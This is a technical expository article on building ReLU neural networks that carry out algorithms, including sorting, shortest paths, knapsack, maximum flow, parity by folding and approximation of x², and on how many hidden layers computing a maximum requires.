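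A shorter formula does the same job whenever |b − c| ≤ β|a| for all allowed inputs:

z = c + β ReLU(a) − ReLU(βa − (b − c)).

It also works when x has several components and the condition switches along a line instead of at a point. With a = x − y, b = x, c = y and β = 1, the last term is always zero and the formula becomes y + ReLU(x − y), which is the maximum used in the comparator.

The branches only have to agree for values that can occur. Huybrechs's network for approximating eˣ contains a statement that switches at x = ½ between e × u and v, where u and v come from earlier layers. If u and v could be any numbers, the result would jump. But at x = ½, u is approximately e^(−½) and v is approximately e^(½), and e × e^(−½) = e^(½), so the two branches meet.

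An ordinary program saves work by running only one branch of an if-statement, but a network computes both branches for every input. For example, *Compiling to recurrent neurons* (2025) translates a small programming language into networks and turns each conditional into a linear combination of both branches' results. Ten levels of nested if-statements can therefore require computing as many as 1,024 branches for every input.

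### Loops, variables and memory

*ReLU Neural Networks of Polynomial Size for Exact Maximum Flow Computation* (Hertrich and Sering, 2021) defines a small programming language that closely matches ReLU networks. Its variables hold real numbers. An instruction can set a variable to a weighted sum of others plus a constant, or to the maximum or minimum of several such sums. A loop can run its rounds in sequence or in parallel, but the number of rounds must be fixed in advance. There are no if-statements, so a program executes the same number of instructions for every input.

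The builder can find the network's size by adding up the layers and units that each instruction needs. A weighted sum adds no layers or units, because it fits between two layers. A maximum of k terms needs ⌈log₂ k⌉ hidden layers and at most 4k units. Depths add when instructions run in sequence, and widths add when they run in parallel. Hertrich and Sering prove that a network with the resulting totals can compute the same function as the program. They also prove the converse, that any ReLU network can be rewritten as a program in this language with the same depth, at most twice the width and at most four times the size. Their networks may contain connections that skip layers; without these, a builder needs extra units to carry values forward.

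Several features of programs thus have direct counterparts in the network. A loop with a fixed number of rounds becomes a series of layers, with one copy of the loop's body for each round. A variable of fixed size, such as a vector with ten entries, becomes a group of units. If a later step needs the variable again, pairs of units carry its value forward, as they do for an idle wire in the sorting network. Huybrechs compares this to a program's stack, the part of memory that holds functions' local variables, whose sizes are known when the program is compiled.

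He finds no counterpart to the heap, from which a program can request more memory while it runs. A feedforward network has a fixed number of units, so it cannot lengthen a list as it runs. Loops that run until some condition holds fail for a similar reason. For example, a program might start with a positive number, subtract 1 until the remainder r is below 1, and then return the smaller of r and 1 − r, which is the distance to the nearest whole number. This function is continuous, but it has a kink at every whole number and halfway between, and a ReLU network has only finitely many linear regions. A builder could unroll the loop into a network for inputs up to 1,000, but no single network works for all positive numbers.

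A recurrent network avoids this limit by feeding its results back through the same layers for as many rounds as the task needs. One of the student assignments in the University of Notre Dame's *Programming Projects* (2024) is to build a recurrent ReLU network that simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer.

### Whole numbers leave room for a step

Continuity is an obstacle only if the allowed inputs can come arbitrarily close to the point where the answer changes. Whole numbers cannot, since two different ones are at least 1 apart. The function

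step(d) = ReLU(d) − ReLU(d − 1)

is 0 for d ≤ 0, climbs from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 for d ≥ 1. It has no jump, but for whole numbers it is an exact test of whether d is positive. The climb lies entirely between 0 and 1, where no whole number falls.

This lets a ReLU network solve the University of Toronto exercise of checking whether four numbers are in strictly increasing order, provided the numbers are whole. Six units in the first hidden layer compute s₁ = step(x₂ − x₁), s₂ = step(x₃ − x₂) and s₃ = step(x₄ − x₃). One unit in the second layer outputs ReLU(s₁ + s₂ + s₃ − 2), which is 1 if all three steps are 1 and 0 otherwise. For (1, 2, 2, 3), the steps are 1, 0 and 1, so the output is 0.

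If every input is 0 or 1, ReLU networks can do almost anything that a computer can do with a fixed number of bits. ReLU(x + y − 1) computes AND, 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y) computes OR, and 1 − x computes NOT, so a network can combine them to copy any digital circuit. Hertrich and Sering conclude that, on such inputs, networks of polynomial size can solve every problem that an ordinary program solves in polynomial time. Polynomial means that the size or running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. They consider it much harder to say which problems small networks can solve for all real inputs.

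### Sorting by counting ranks

With an exact step, a network can also sort in a way that uses no comparators. It counts how many entries must come before each entry, which gives that entry's *rank*, and then sends the entry to the position with that number. Suppose that the list has N whole numbers between 0 and 10. For each pair with i < j, let

sᵢⱼ = ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ + 1) − ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ).

This is 1 if xᵢ ≤ xⱼ and 0 otherwise, so it indicates whether entry i goes before entry j in the sorted order. Equal entries keep their original order. The rank rⱼ is the number of entries that go before entry j, found by adding sᵢⱼ for every entry i earlier in the list and 1 − sⱼᵢ for every later one. The first hidden layer needs two units for each pair and one unit to carry each entry, for a total of N².

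For the list (5, 2, 9), the three comparisons are

- s₁₂ = ReLU(−2) − ReLU(−3) = 0, so 5 does not go before 2;
- s₁₃ = ReLU(5) − ReLU(4) = 1, so 5 goes before 9;
- s₂₃ = ReLU(8) − ReLU(7) = 1, so 2 goes before 9.

The ranks are r₁ = (1 − 0) + (1 − 1) = 1, r₂ = 0 + (1 − 1) = 0 and r₃ = 1 + 1 = 2.

The next two layers put the entries in place. If we number the positions from 0, the entry xᵢ contributes

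ReLU(xᵢ − 10|rᵢ − k|)

to position k. If rᵢ = k, this is xᵢ. If not, the subtracted amount is at least 10 and the result is 0, because no entry exceeds 10. The second hidden layer computes the absolute values, with two units for each entry and position, and carries the N entries forward. The third computes the contributions, and the output layer adds them up for each position.

| Entry | Rank | To position 0 | To position 1 | To position 2 |
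|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | ReLU(5 − 10) = 0 | ReLU(5 − 0) = 5 | ReLU(5 − 10) = 0 |
| 2 | 0 | ReLU(2 − 0) = 2 | ReLU(2 − 10) = 0 | ReLU(2 − 20) = 0 |
| 9 | 2 | ReLU(9 − 20) = 0 | ReLU(9 − 10) = 0 | ReLU(9 − 0) = 9 |
| **Output** | | **2** | **5** | **9** |

The rule for ties gives equal entries different ranks. If each rank counted only strictly smaller entries, both 4s in the list (4, 4, 1) would have rank 1. Position 1 would receive 4 + 4 = 8, position 2 would receive nothing, and the output would be (1, 8, 0). With the rule, the ranks are 1, 2 and 0, and the output is (1, 4, 4).

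To sort N entries, the rank-counting network uses three hidden layers with N², 2N² + N and N² units, for a total of 39 units when N is 3 and 1,040 when N is 16. The bitonic network sorts sixteen entries with 320 units, but it needs ten hidden layers. For 16,384 entries, the rank-counting network would need more than a billion units and the bitonic network about 3.4 million.

The ranks are weighted sums of the first layer's outputs, so a network with one hidden layer can return the ranks of whole numbers, although no ReLU network can do this for all real numbers.

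Rank counting can fail when the inputs are not integers. For the list (2.5, 2), the comparison gives s₁₂ = ReLU(0.5) − ReLU(−0.5) = 0.5, so both entries have rank 0.5. Each is then half a position away from both places, so the network subtracts 10 × 0.5 = 5 from each entry. Every contribution becomes zero, and the output is (0, 0). The comparator sorts this list correctly, since 2 − ReLU(2 − 2.5) = 2 and 2 + ReLU(2.5 − 2) = 2.5. Rank counting does work if the entries arrive as (2, 2.5), because the tie rule makes the step rise between differences of 0 and 1, and here the difference is −0.5. A test with only that ordering would miss the fault. Doubling the inputs and their upper limit makes the method exact for multiples of 0.5, but it would then fail on (2.25, 2).

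A third hidden layer is not necessary. Dutta, Safran and Valiant (2026), in *The Median is Easier than it Looks*, compare all pairs in one hidden layer, then select the entry with the desired rank in a second. For whole numbers between 0 and 10, one way to do this uses

ReLU(xᵢ + 10(k − rᵢ)) − 10 ReLU(k − rᵢ),

which is xᵢ if its rank is at most k and 0 if its rank is higher. Subtracting the same expression for k − 1 leaves xᵢ only if its rank is exactly k.

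Dutta and colleagues accept an approximate answer so that their network can take real inputs. If the N inputs are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, two of them rarely lie very close together, so a steep enough step is usually correct. They prove that the expected squared error in the median can be brought below any chosen ε with weights no larger than 12N⁴/ε. For sixteen inputs and an error of 0.0001, that bound is nearly eight billion. However large the weights are, some lists still contain two values too close for the step to separate.

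### Shortest paths and knapsack

Some algorithms need hardly any changes because they already consist of additions and minima. One is the Bellman–Ford algorithm for finding the shortest path from a starting point to every other point in a road network. Let f(i, v) be the length of the shortest path to v that uses at most i roads. Then

f(i, v) = min over u of [f(i − 1, u) + length of the road from u to v],

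where u can also be v itself, at a length of zero. For example, suppose that roads lead from S to A (length 4), S to B (1), B to A (2), A to T (1) and B to T (5). With one road, A is at distance 4 and B at 1. With two, A is at distance min(4, 1 + 2) = 3 and T at min(4 + 1, 1 + 5) = 5. With three, T is at distance min(5, 3 + 1, 1 + 5) = 4, which is the final answer.

Hertrich and Skutella (2020), in *Provably Good Solutions to the Knapsack Problem via Neural Networks of Bounded Size*, point out that each round of this algorithm translates directly into layers. For n points, the network needs a number of hidden layers proportional to n log n and a number of units proportional to n³ log n. Hertrich and Sering later counted at most 4n units for a minimum of n terms, which removes the logarithm from the number of units. To find the distances between all pairs of points, a network can double the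 permitted number of roads in each round by taking the minimum over all midpoints. This needs about log₂ n rounds and a depth proportional to (log n)². These networks return the length of the shortest path but not the path itself, which can switch to another route when a road's length changes slightly.

Knapsack is harder to translate. Each of n items has a size and a profit, and the task is to choose items with the highest total profit that fit into a knapsack of size 1. The profits are whole numbers, while the sizes can be any real numbers from 0 to 1. A standard method keeps a table in which f(p) is the smallest total size of a selection with a profit of at least p. When it considers a new item with profit q and size s, it updates each entry to

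min(f(p), f(p − q) + s),

where the first option leaves the item out and the second includes it. The difficulty is that q is an input, so which table entry the network has to read depends on the data, while its connections are fixed.

Hertrich and Skutella solve this by testing every possible profit k. For each k, two units in the first hidden layer compute ReLU(2(q − k)) and ReLU(2(k − q)). Both are 0 if k = q, and otherwise one of them is at least 2. The second layer subtracts these two outputs from f(p − k) and applies ReLU. Hertrich and Skutella cap all table entries at 2, so the result is f(p − q) if k = q and 0 otherwise. The third layer computes the minimum. The rank-counting network above computes its contributions in the same way, with ranks in place of profits.

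For example, let the new item have profit 3 and size 0.4, and let f(5) = 0.9 and f(2) = 0.3. To update f(5), the second layer keeps f(2) and sets f(1), f(3) and f(4) to zero. The third layer outputs ReLU(0.9 − (0.4 + 0.3)) = 0.2, and the new value of f(5) is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7.

If P is an upper limit on the total profit, one update takes 2P + P(P − 1)/2 + P hidden units, or 75 for P = 10. The network repeats the update for each of the n items, so it has 3n hidden layers and a number of units proportional to nP². Knapsack is NP-hard, so computer scientists do not expect any method to solve every case in polynomial time. The network does not contradict this, because P can be enormous even when it has few digits. By rounding the profits, Hertrich and Skutella also obtain a network of fixed width w that guarantees at least 1 − Cn²/√w of the best profit, where C is a constant.

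The ordinary method updates only P table entries for each item, so the network might not need a width proportional to P². Hertrich and Skutella could not prove that it does. They trained networks with three hidden layers to perform one update, for 25 values of P from 3 to 75, and widened each network until its mean squared error fell to 0.005. A curve with a quadratic term fitted the required widths significantly better than a straight line did (p = 0.011). They caution that wide networks may be harder to train, in which case the curve would reflect training difficulty rather than what the networks can represent.

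The network outputs the finished table, and the best profit is the largest p for which f(p) ≤ 1. A ReLU network cannot compute this profit for all real sizes, because its output changes continuously with the sizes while the best profit can jump. With two items of profit 1, one of size 0.5 and the other of size s, the best profit drops from 2 to 1 as s passes 0.5. The list of chosen items also jumps, so an ordinary program has to recover it from the tables afterwards.

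### Algorithms rebuilt without branches

For other problems, all the textbook algorithms make decisions that can change abruptly when the input changes slightly, even though the answer is continuous. One example is computing the total weight of a *minimum spanning tree*, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all points of a network. Kruskal's algorithm goes through the links from lowest to highest weight and keeps each one that does not close a loop. A tiny change in one weight can alter the order and therefore which links are chosen, but the total weight changes only slightly.

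Hertrich and Sering compute the total price with a different algorithm, which removes one point at a time. It first finds the price y of the cheapest link from that point to any other and adds y to the total. Then, for each pair of remaining points, it adds the prices of their two links to the removed point and subtracts y, which the total already includes. If the result is lower than the price of the pair's direct link, it becomes that link's new price. Suppose the links 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3 between three points have prices 4, 1 and 2. Removing point 3 gives y = min(1, 2) = 1, and the new price of link 1–2 is min(4, 1 + 2 − 1) = 2. Removing point 2 then adds 2, so the total is 1 + 2 = 3, the price of the two cheapest original links.

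They obtained this algorithm from an earlier formula of Fomin and colleagues that uses only addition, multiplication and division. If we replace every addition in such a formula by a minimum, every multiplication by an addition and every division by a subtraction, we get a formula that a ReLU network can compute. For example, xy + z becomes min(x + y, z). The original formula must not contain subtractions, because no operation undoes a minimum.

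*Arithmetic Circuits and Neural Networks for Regular Matroids* (Hertrich, Kober and Loho, 2025) extends the method from spanning trees to regular matroids. A matroid is a set of elements with a rule for which combinations count as independent. In a graph, for example, the elements are the links, and a set of links is independent if it contains no loop. Regular matroids include all those that come from graphs in this way. The network finds the greatest total weight of any independent set of the largest possible size.

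The *maximum flow* problem is to send as much as possible from a source to a sink through pipes of limited capacity. The Edmonds–Karp algorithm repeatedly finds the path with the fewest pipes that still has room and fills it. If the direct pipe from source to sink has capacity 0 and a detour has capacity 1, the first round sends 1 along the detour. If the direct pipe's capacity rises to 0.001, the first round instead sends 0.001 directly and nothing along the detour. No layer of a ReLU network can represent the flow after the first round for all capacities.

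For each point v and each number of pipes i, Hertrich and Sering's replacement uses only maxima and minima to compute how much could flow from v to the sink along a single path of exactly i pipes. If there is no such path, the amount is 0. The algorithm then pushes flow from the source towards the sink, limited at each pipe by these amounts, and returns any flow that got stuck on the way. It does this m times for each path length from 1 to n − 1, where m is the number of pipes and n the number of points. When no path of the current length has room, it sends zero flow. An ordinary program would skip this step, but running it does no harm, so the algorithm doesn't need to test whether a path exists.

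The resulting network returns the flow through every pipe as well as the total. It can do this because the algorithm's solution changes gradually with the capacities, unlike the choice of links in a spanning tree. The network is very deep, with few units in each layer. Hertrich and Sering think a much shallower network of polynomial size is unlikely to exist because, under mild conditions, it would give a fast parallel algorithm for a problem that computer scientists believe has to be solved largely step by step.

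The table gives the growth rates of these networks, without constant factors.

| Problem | What the network returns | Hidden layers | Hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths from one of n points | Lengths | n log n | n³ log n |
| Shortest paths between all pairs of n points | Lengths | (log n)² | n³ (log n)² |
| Knapsack with n items and profit limit P | Smallest size for each profit | n | nP² |
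| Minimum spanning tree on n points | Total price | n log n | n³ |
| Maximum flow with n points and m pipes | Flow through each pipe | m²n² | m²n² |

The spanning-tree and flow networks show that a ReLU network may be able to solve a problem even if the familiar algorithm for it contains a jump, because another algorithm may avoid the jump. According to Hertrich and colleagues, nobody knows whether there are continuous piecewise linear functions that an ordinary program can compute in polynomial time but that require ReLU networks of exponential size. Hertrich and Sering suggested next trying the problem of pairing up all the points of a graph so that the total weight of the links between partners is as low as possible. Ordinary programs solve it efficiently, but in 2021 Hertrich and Sering did not know whether a ReLU network of polynomial size can compute even the minimum weight.

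## In what sense are these networks recursive and parallel?

Huybrechs describes his networks as "typically recursive and parallel", two terms from programming. A program works in parallel if it carries out several operations at once. A function is recursive if it calls itself, usually on a simpler version of the problem, until it reaches a case it can answer directly.

### Layers as function calls

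Units in the same layer depend only on the outputs of the layer before, so they can all run in parallel. The network is recursive because each layer takes the previous layer's result as its input, just as a function can take its own result as its next input. In Huybrechs's examples, each function call corresponds to one layer, so a network with ten hidden layers can nest at most ten calls.

Bitonic sort shows both properties. Huybrechs's program for it has three nested loops. The innermost loop goes through the list and puts pairs of entries in order. These comparisons form one stage, so a single hidden layer does them all. The outermost loop sets the length of the groups to merge, and the middle loop sets the distance between compared entries. Each round of these two loops works on the list that the previous round produced, so the rounds become successive layers. For sixteen numbers, the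 network's ten layers replace the 80 steps of a program that makes one comparison at a time.

The merging can also be written as a recursive function that compares the two halves of a list and then calls itself on each half. Merging sixteen entries this way takes fifteen calls: one on sixteen entries, two on eight, four on four and eight on two. The network needs only four layers, one for each level of the recursion, because calls at the same level act on separate parts of the list and run in parallel.

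### Parity by repeated folding

Sorting needs wide layers as well as many of them. A function of a single number shows more clearly what repetition adds. The *hat function* rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0:

g(x) = 2x for 0 ≤ x ≤ ½, and g(x) = 2(1 − x) for ½ ≤ x ≤ 1.

For inputs between 0 and 1, two ReLU units compute the function g(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½), which Telgarsky (2015) calls the mirror map in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*. It folds the interval at its midpoint, so x and 1 − x map to the same point, then stretches the result to the original length.

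Let gₛ be the function that applies g to its own result until it has done so s times. A network for gₛ needs s hidden layers of two units each, and every fold uses the same weights. (Telgarsky counts 2s layers because he adds another ReLU after each fold, but values between 0 and 1 pass through it unchanged.)

If k is a whole number from 0 to 2ˢ, then gₛ(k/2ˢ) is exactly 0 when k is even and exactly 1 when k is odd. With three folds, 5/8 and 6/8 give

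- 5/8 → 3/4 → 1/2 → 1, so 5 is odd;
- 6/8 → 1/2 → 1 → 0, so 6 is even.

This always works because each fold preserves the parity of the numerator. If the input is k/2ˢ, one fold halves the denominator and turns the numerator into either k or 2ˢ − k, which have the same parity because 2ˢ is even. The same argument applies to every later fold, provided we do not cancel common factors. After s folds the denominator is 1 and the numerator is 0 or 1, so the output is the parity of k.

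Dividing the first layer's input weights by 2ˢ lets the network take k itself as input. The network is exact only for whole numbers in the chosen range. For k = 5.5, it returns 0.5. For whole numbers in the range, 32-bit arithmetic causes no rounding error for up to 24 folds, because the format can store every intermediate value exactly.

### Pieces add with width and multiply with depth

The hat function has two linear pieces on the interval from 0 to 1. Each further fold doubles the number of pieces, because whatever the later layers compute on the whole interval appears twice over the input interval, once forwards and once mirrored. The graph of gₛ is therefore a sawtooth with 2ˢ pieces.

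The bound of Arora and colleagues limits a network with one hidden layer of m units to m + 1 pieces. To return the correct parity of every whole number from 0 to 2ˢ, the output must alternately rise and fall across the 2ˢ intervals between them, which takes at least 2ˢ pieces and therefore at least 2ˢ − 1 units. Nakhleh and Nowak (2026), in *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, give the same minimum for the sawtooth itself.

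| Folds | Units in the folding network | Linear pieces | Units needed in one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,024 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 40 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,575 |

The network with one hidden layer still fails when its output is rounded to 0 or 1. Telgarsky proves that a function with t pieces misclassifies at least (n − 4t)/(3n) of n evenly spaced points with alternating labels. A hidden layer of 100 units gives at most 101 pieces, so the network misclassifies at least 20% of 1,024 such points. The folding network classifies all of them correctly with 20 units.

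Adding two piecewise linear functions of one variable creates no new kinks, so the sum has at most as many kinks as the two functions combined. Composing them can multiply the number of linear pieces, because each piece of the inner function can sweep across every kink of the outer one. A network with l hidden layers of m units therefore has at most (2m)ˡ pieces along a line, a bound that grows exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width. Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, uses this difference to prove that for every k there is a ReLU network with about 2k³ layers and 3k³ units that no ReLU network with at most k layers and 2ᵏ units approximates well. The average gap between their outputs on inputs from 0 to 1 is at least 1/64.

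Folding also works with several inputs. For example, taking the absolute value of both coordinates folds the four quadrants of the plane onto one, so the next layers treat the four points (±x, ±y) alike. According to *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014), each hidden layer of a deep network folds the previous layer's output in this way, though the folds need not follow the axes or preserve lengths.

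Folding uses few units, but it is not efficient by every measure. The slopes of gₛ are 2ˢ and −2ˢ, which a network of a few units reaches by doubling its values repeatedly. Nakhleh and Nowak measure a network by multiplying the absolute values of the weights along each path from input to output and adding up the results. For the sawtooth, this total is at least (2ˢ − 1) × 2ˢ at any depth, which is over a million for ten folds, so the advantage of depth disappears.

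The folds must also have the right height. If the hat reached only ½ instead of 1, a second fold would leave every value where it was, and the network would have two pieces however many layers it had. A builder can choose the height, but random weights rarely produce folds that fit together. In an example from *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, a randomly initialised network with two hidden layers of ten units has 114 linear regions, and one with five hidden layers of five units has 110. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) proves that, at initialisation, the average number of regions along a line grows only linearly with the number of units. Milkert, Hyde and Laine have to restrict the weights to get exponentially many linear regions from the start in *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization* (2023).

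### Approximating x² with folds

The same recursion gives an efficient approximation to x² between 0 and 1. Huybrechs folds the interval at a point p, which he calls the pivot, but does not stretch it afterwards. Any x above p moves to 2p − x, and any x below p stays put. For x above p,

x² = (2p − x)² + 4p(x − p).

The square of x is therefore the square of a smaller number, the folded value, plus an affine correction. A single unit, ReLU(x − p), is enough to give both the folded value and the correction. Subtracting twice the unit's output from x gives the folded value, and multiplying the output by 4p gives the correction. When x is below p, the unit outputs 0, so x stays the same and the correction is zero.

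The first pivot is ½, which folds the interval from 0 to 1 onto the interval from 0 to ½. The next pivots are ¼, ⅛ and so on. The network adds up the corrections and treats the square of the last folded value as zero. For x = 0.8 and three folds, this gives:

| Pivot | Value before the fold | ReLU(value − pivot) | Correction | Value after the fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
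| 0.25 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.075 | 0.0375 | 0.05 |

The corrections sum to 0.6375. The true square is 0.64, and the difference of 0.0025 is 0.05², the part that the network ignored.

The general error bound follows in the same way. Each fold replaces one square by another square plus a correction, without any error. After L folds, x² therefore equals the sum of all the corrections plus the square of the last folded value. That value lies between 0 and 2⁻ᴸ, so the error is at most (2⁻ᴸ)² = 2⁻²ᴸ. Each extra fold divides the bound by four, and ten folds bring it below one in a million. (Huybrechs's printed formula for the sum applies each correction to the value after the fold instead of before it, which would make every correction zero. His program and his theorem are correct.)

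Each layer needs at most three units: one for the fold, one to carry the current value, and one to carry the running total. One unit is enough to carry each of these values because they are never negative.

Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, writes the approximation with the sawtooth functions instead:

x² ≈ x − g₁(x)/4 − g₂(x)/16 − … − g_L(x)/4ᴸ.

Huybrechs obtains the same function if he replaces the last square with a straight line through its two endpoints instead of with zero. The largest error is then 2⁻²ᴸ⁻², a quarter of the earlier bound, but the error is not smaller for every input. For x = 0.8 and three folds, the line gives 0.64375 and zero gives 0.6375, which is closer to the exact value of 0.64.

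Huybrechs credits the formula to Telgarsky, but Telgarsky's 2015 paper contains only the sawtooth. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* credits Yarotsky with linking the sawtooth to the square. The construction is still in use. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) include it in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* among their tools for analysing how well ReLU networks approximate smooth functions.

The best approximation of x² by p straight pieces has an error of 1/(8p²). To match the accuracy of Yarotsky's version with ten folds, a network with one hidden layer would need at least 724 units, whereas the folding network needs no more than thirty. Adding ten more folds would increase the number of units about a thousandfold in the network with one hidden layer, but only double it in the folding network.

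### Exponentials, sines and products

Folding x² is easy because the correction is a fixed affine function that is zero at the pivot, so a ReLU can switch it on without a jump. Most functions lack this property. For the exponential function, the relation between a point and its mirror image is

eˣ = e²ᵖ × e^(−(2p − x)).

Huybrechs therefore approximates eˣ and e⁻ˣ together. Whenever x is above the pivot, the program takes the two results for the folded value, swaps them, and multiplies each by a constant. On the short interval that remains after the last fold, it approximates them by 1 + x and 1 − x. With a single fold at ½, x = 0.8 becomes 0.2, so the approximation to e^0.8 is e × (1 − 0.2) ≈ 2.175; the true value is about 2.226. As with x², each further fold reduces the error about fourfold.

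The multipliers differ on the two sides of the pivot, but the network's weights are fixed, so Huybrechs needs his conditional construction here. He works out its constants separately for each function.

This also changes the shape of the network. For x², each layer can add its correction to a running total as soon as it has made its fold. For eˣ, the first call cannot finish until all the calls inside it have returned their results, as in an ordinary recursive program. The network therefore has L layers that fold, followed by L layers that unfold in the opposite order, so each call takes two layers instead of one. The network is also about 2L units wide, because it must carry each intermediate value from the layer that computed it to the matching unfolding layer.

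Sines and cosines work in much the same way, because the formulas for sin(2p − x) and cos(2p − x) each involve both sin x and cos x. Huybrechs first approximates them between 0 and π. He then puts the sawtooth in front of the cosine network to fold a much longer interval onto that one. This works because the cosine is symmetric about every multiple of π. Ten extra layers extend the interval to 1,024π.

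For a product, the relation is xy = 2py − (2p − x)y. Folding only x leaves an error of up to 2⁻ᴸ, so Huybrechs folds x and y in turn, which reduces the error to 2⁻²ᴸ. This again needs the conditional construction. Yarotsky avoids that construction by computing a product from three squares: xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2.

All these networks can only approximate their functions, however many folds they use, because the functions are curved. But the sorting network is exact for every list of real numbers, and the parity network is exact for every whole number in its range.

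### Special cases

By definition, every feedforward network is parallel within its layers and sequential from one layer to the next. Huybrechs makes a stronger claim about his own networks, in which he can name the operation that each layer performs and the larger procedure that the operation belongs to. He can name them because he started from the procedure, and he does not prove that other networks have one.

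Huybrechs regards his networks as special cases. He picked functions with a known formula linking their values at x and 2p − x, and he leaves open whether anyone could find such relations from data. His networks are also sparse, meaning most of their weights are zero. In the folding networks this is because each step uses only the result of the next finer one, though a network could in principle combine the results of all the finer steps at once. Even his densest example, which approximates the powers of x up to x¹⁰ with 25 folds, has mostly zero weights. He expects dense networks, seen as algorithms, to be more parallel and to link more scales at once, but he concedes that his examples "fall short of providing insight" into them.

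## Does exact computation need many layers?

The sawtooth from the last section fits into a single hidden layer with enough units, so depth only saves units there. With several inputs, some functions can't be computed with one hidden layer, however wide, and for years nobody knew how many layers they need. Most work on this question concerns the maximum of N numbers. In October 2026, *Two ReLU Layers Is All You Need* (Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues, 2026) proved that two hidden layers are always enough, for the maximum and for every other continuous piecewise linear function. This disproved the leading conjecture, from 2021, that the number of layers has to grow with N. However, in every known general construction, the width of the second layer grows faster than exponentially with N.

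### The tournament

A *tournament* finds the largest of N numbers by knockout. The first hidden layer takes the maximum of each pair, the second takes the maximum of each pair of winners, and so on until one number is left. Each match returns only the maximum, so it needs just three of the comparator's four units. For the list (3, 8, 5, 1, 9, 2, 4, 7), the winners are 8, 5, 9 and 7 after the first layer, 8 and 9 after the second, and 9 after the third. The three layers have 12, 6 and 3 units.

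A tournament among N numbers has ⌈log₂ N⌉ hidden layers, so a million numbers take twenty layers. If N is a power of two, the network has 3(N − 1) units. Otherwise, whenever a number has no opponent, two extra units carry it into the next round.

Mukherjee and Basu argued in 2017 that a ReLU network with one hidden layer cannot compute the maximum of even three numbers. Each unit in such a network has its kink along an entire plane, and the slope changes by the same amount everywhere on that plane. If several units share a plane, their total change is also the same everywhere on it. The maximum of x, y and z has a kink at x = y where z is smaller than both, but not where z is larger, because the maximum there is z. The total change would therefore have to be zero on one part of the plane and nonzero on another, which is impossible. Mukherjee and Basu's proof overlooked that units sharing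 a plane can cancel each other's kinks. Safran (2026) points out this gap and gives a proof without it in *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks*.

### Why the maximum decides the matter

The theorem of Wang and Sun breaks any continuous piecewise linear function of n inputs into maxima of at most n + 1 affine functions, added or subtracted. The median of three numbers, for example, is

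median(x, y, z) = x + y + z − max(x, y, z) + max(−x, −y, −z).

For (5, 2, 9), this gives 16 − 9 − 2 = 5. A builder can run the two networks for the maximum side by side and combine their results in the output layer, which adds no hidden layers. The affine functions inside each maximum add none either, because the builder can combine them with the first layer's weights. Therefore, if k hidden layers are enough for the maximum of n + 1 numbers, they are enough for every continuous piecewise linear function of n inputs.

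The reverse also holds. The maximum of x₀, x₁, …, xₙ equals x₀ + max(0, x₁ − x₀, …, xₙ − x₀), so if computing the maximum of n + 1 numbers needs many layers, then so does computing max(0, y₁, …, yₙ), which has only n inputs.

In 2021, Hertrich, Basu, Di Summa and Skutella conjectured that the tournament is optimal, meaning that no network computes the maximum of N numbers with fewer than ⌈log₂ N⌉ hidden layers. The smallest open case was five numbers, for which the tournament takes three rounds. Several groups then proved lower bounds for restricted networks. Haase, Hertrich and Loho (2023) confirmed the conjecture for networks whose weights are all whole numbers. Averkov, Hojny and Merkert (2025) proved that networks whose weights are decimal fractions, such as 0.25, need at least log₃ N layers. Valerdi confirmed the conjecture for *input-convex* networks, in which later layers may add the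 outputs of hidden units but not subtract them. Grillo, Hertrich and Loho showed that the depth must grow at least as fast as log log N if the units have kinks only where two inputs tie.

In hindsight, each restriction excluded something the two-layer networks rely on. These networks divide by numbers such as 3, they subtract the outputs of hidden units from one another, and many of their units have kinks where the maximum function has none.

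### Five numbers, twelve numbers, all numbers

Bakaev, Brunck, Hertrich, Stade and Yehudayoff disproved the conjecture with a network that finds the maximum of five numbers in two hidden layers. By using this network repeatedly, they reduced the number of hidden layers for N numbers to ⌈log₃(N − 2)⌉ + 1. In July 2026, *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra*, by Rueß and colleagues, used a computer search to extend the two-layer result to twelve numbers.

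Their search combines terms such as

max( max(x₁, x₂) + max(x₃, x₄), max(x₁, x₃) + max(x₂, x₅) ).

The first hidden layer computes the inner maxima and the second computes the outer one. The output layer adds up many such terms, each multiplied by an unknown coefficient. The order of the inputs does not affect their maximum, so Rueß and colleagues average each term over all orderings of the inputs. They then need to check only lists in ascending order. On such a list, max(x₂, x₅) is x₅, and each averaged term reduces to a weighted sum of the inputs plus some ReLUs of weighted sums. The coefficients must make all the ReLUs cancel and leave exactly the last entry. These conditions form a finite system of linear equations, which a computer can solve in exact fractions.

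Wang and Basu (2026), in *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks*, independently found solutions for five to eight numbers with a similar search. Their system grows from 20 equations and 131 unknowns for five numbers to 21,953 equations and 193,623 unknowns for eight. They could not solve the systems for nine and ten numbers exactly in the computing time they had.

The table gives the largest N that each method can handle with a given number of hidden layers.

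| Hidden layers | Tournament | Bakaev and colleagues | Rueß and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| 3 | 8 | 11 | 72 |
| 4 | 16 | 29 | 432 |

Rueß and colleagues conjectured that two hidden layers are enough for every N, but thought a proof would probably need new theoretical ideas. Three months later, Brunck and colleagues, including four members of the same team, published two proofs.

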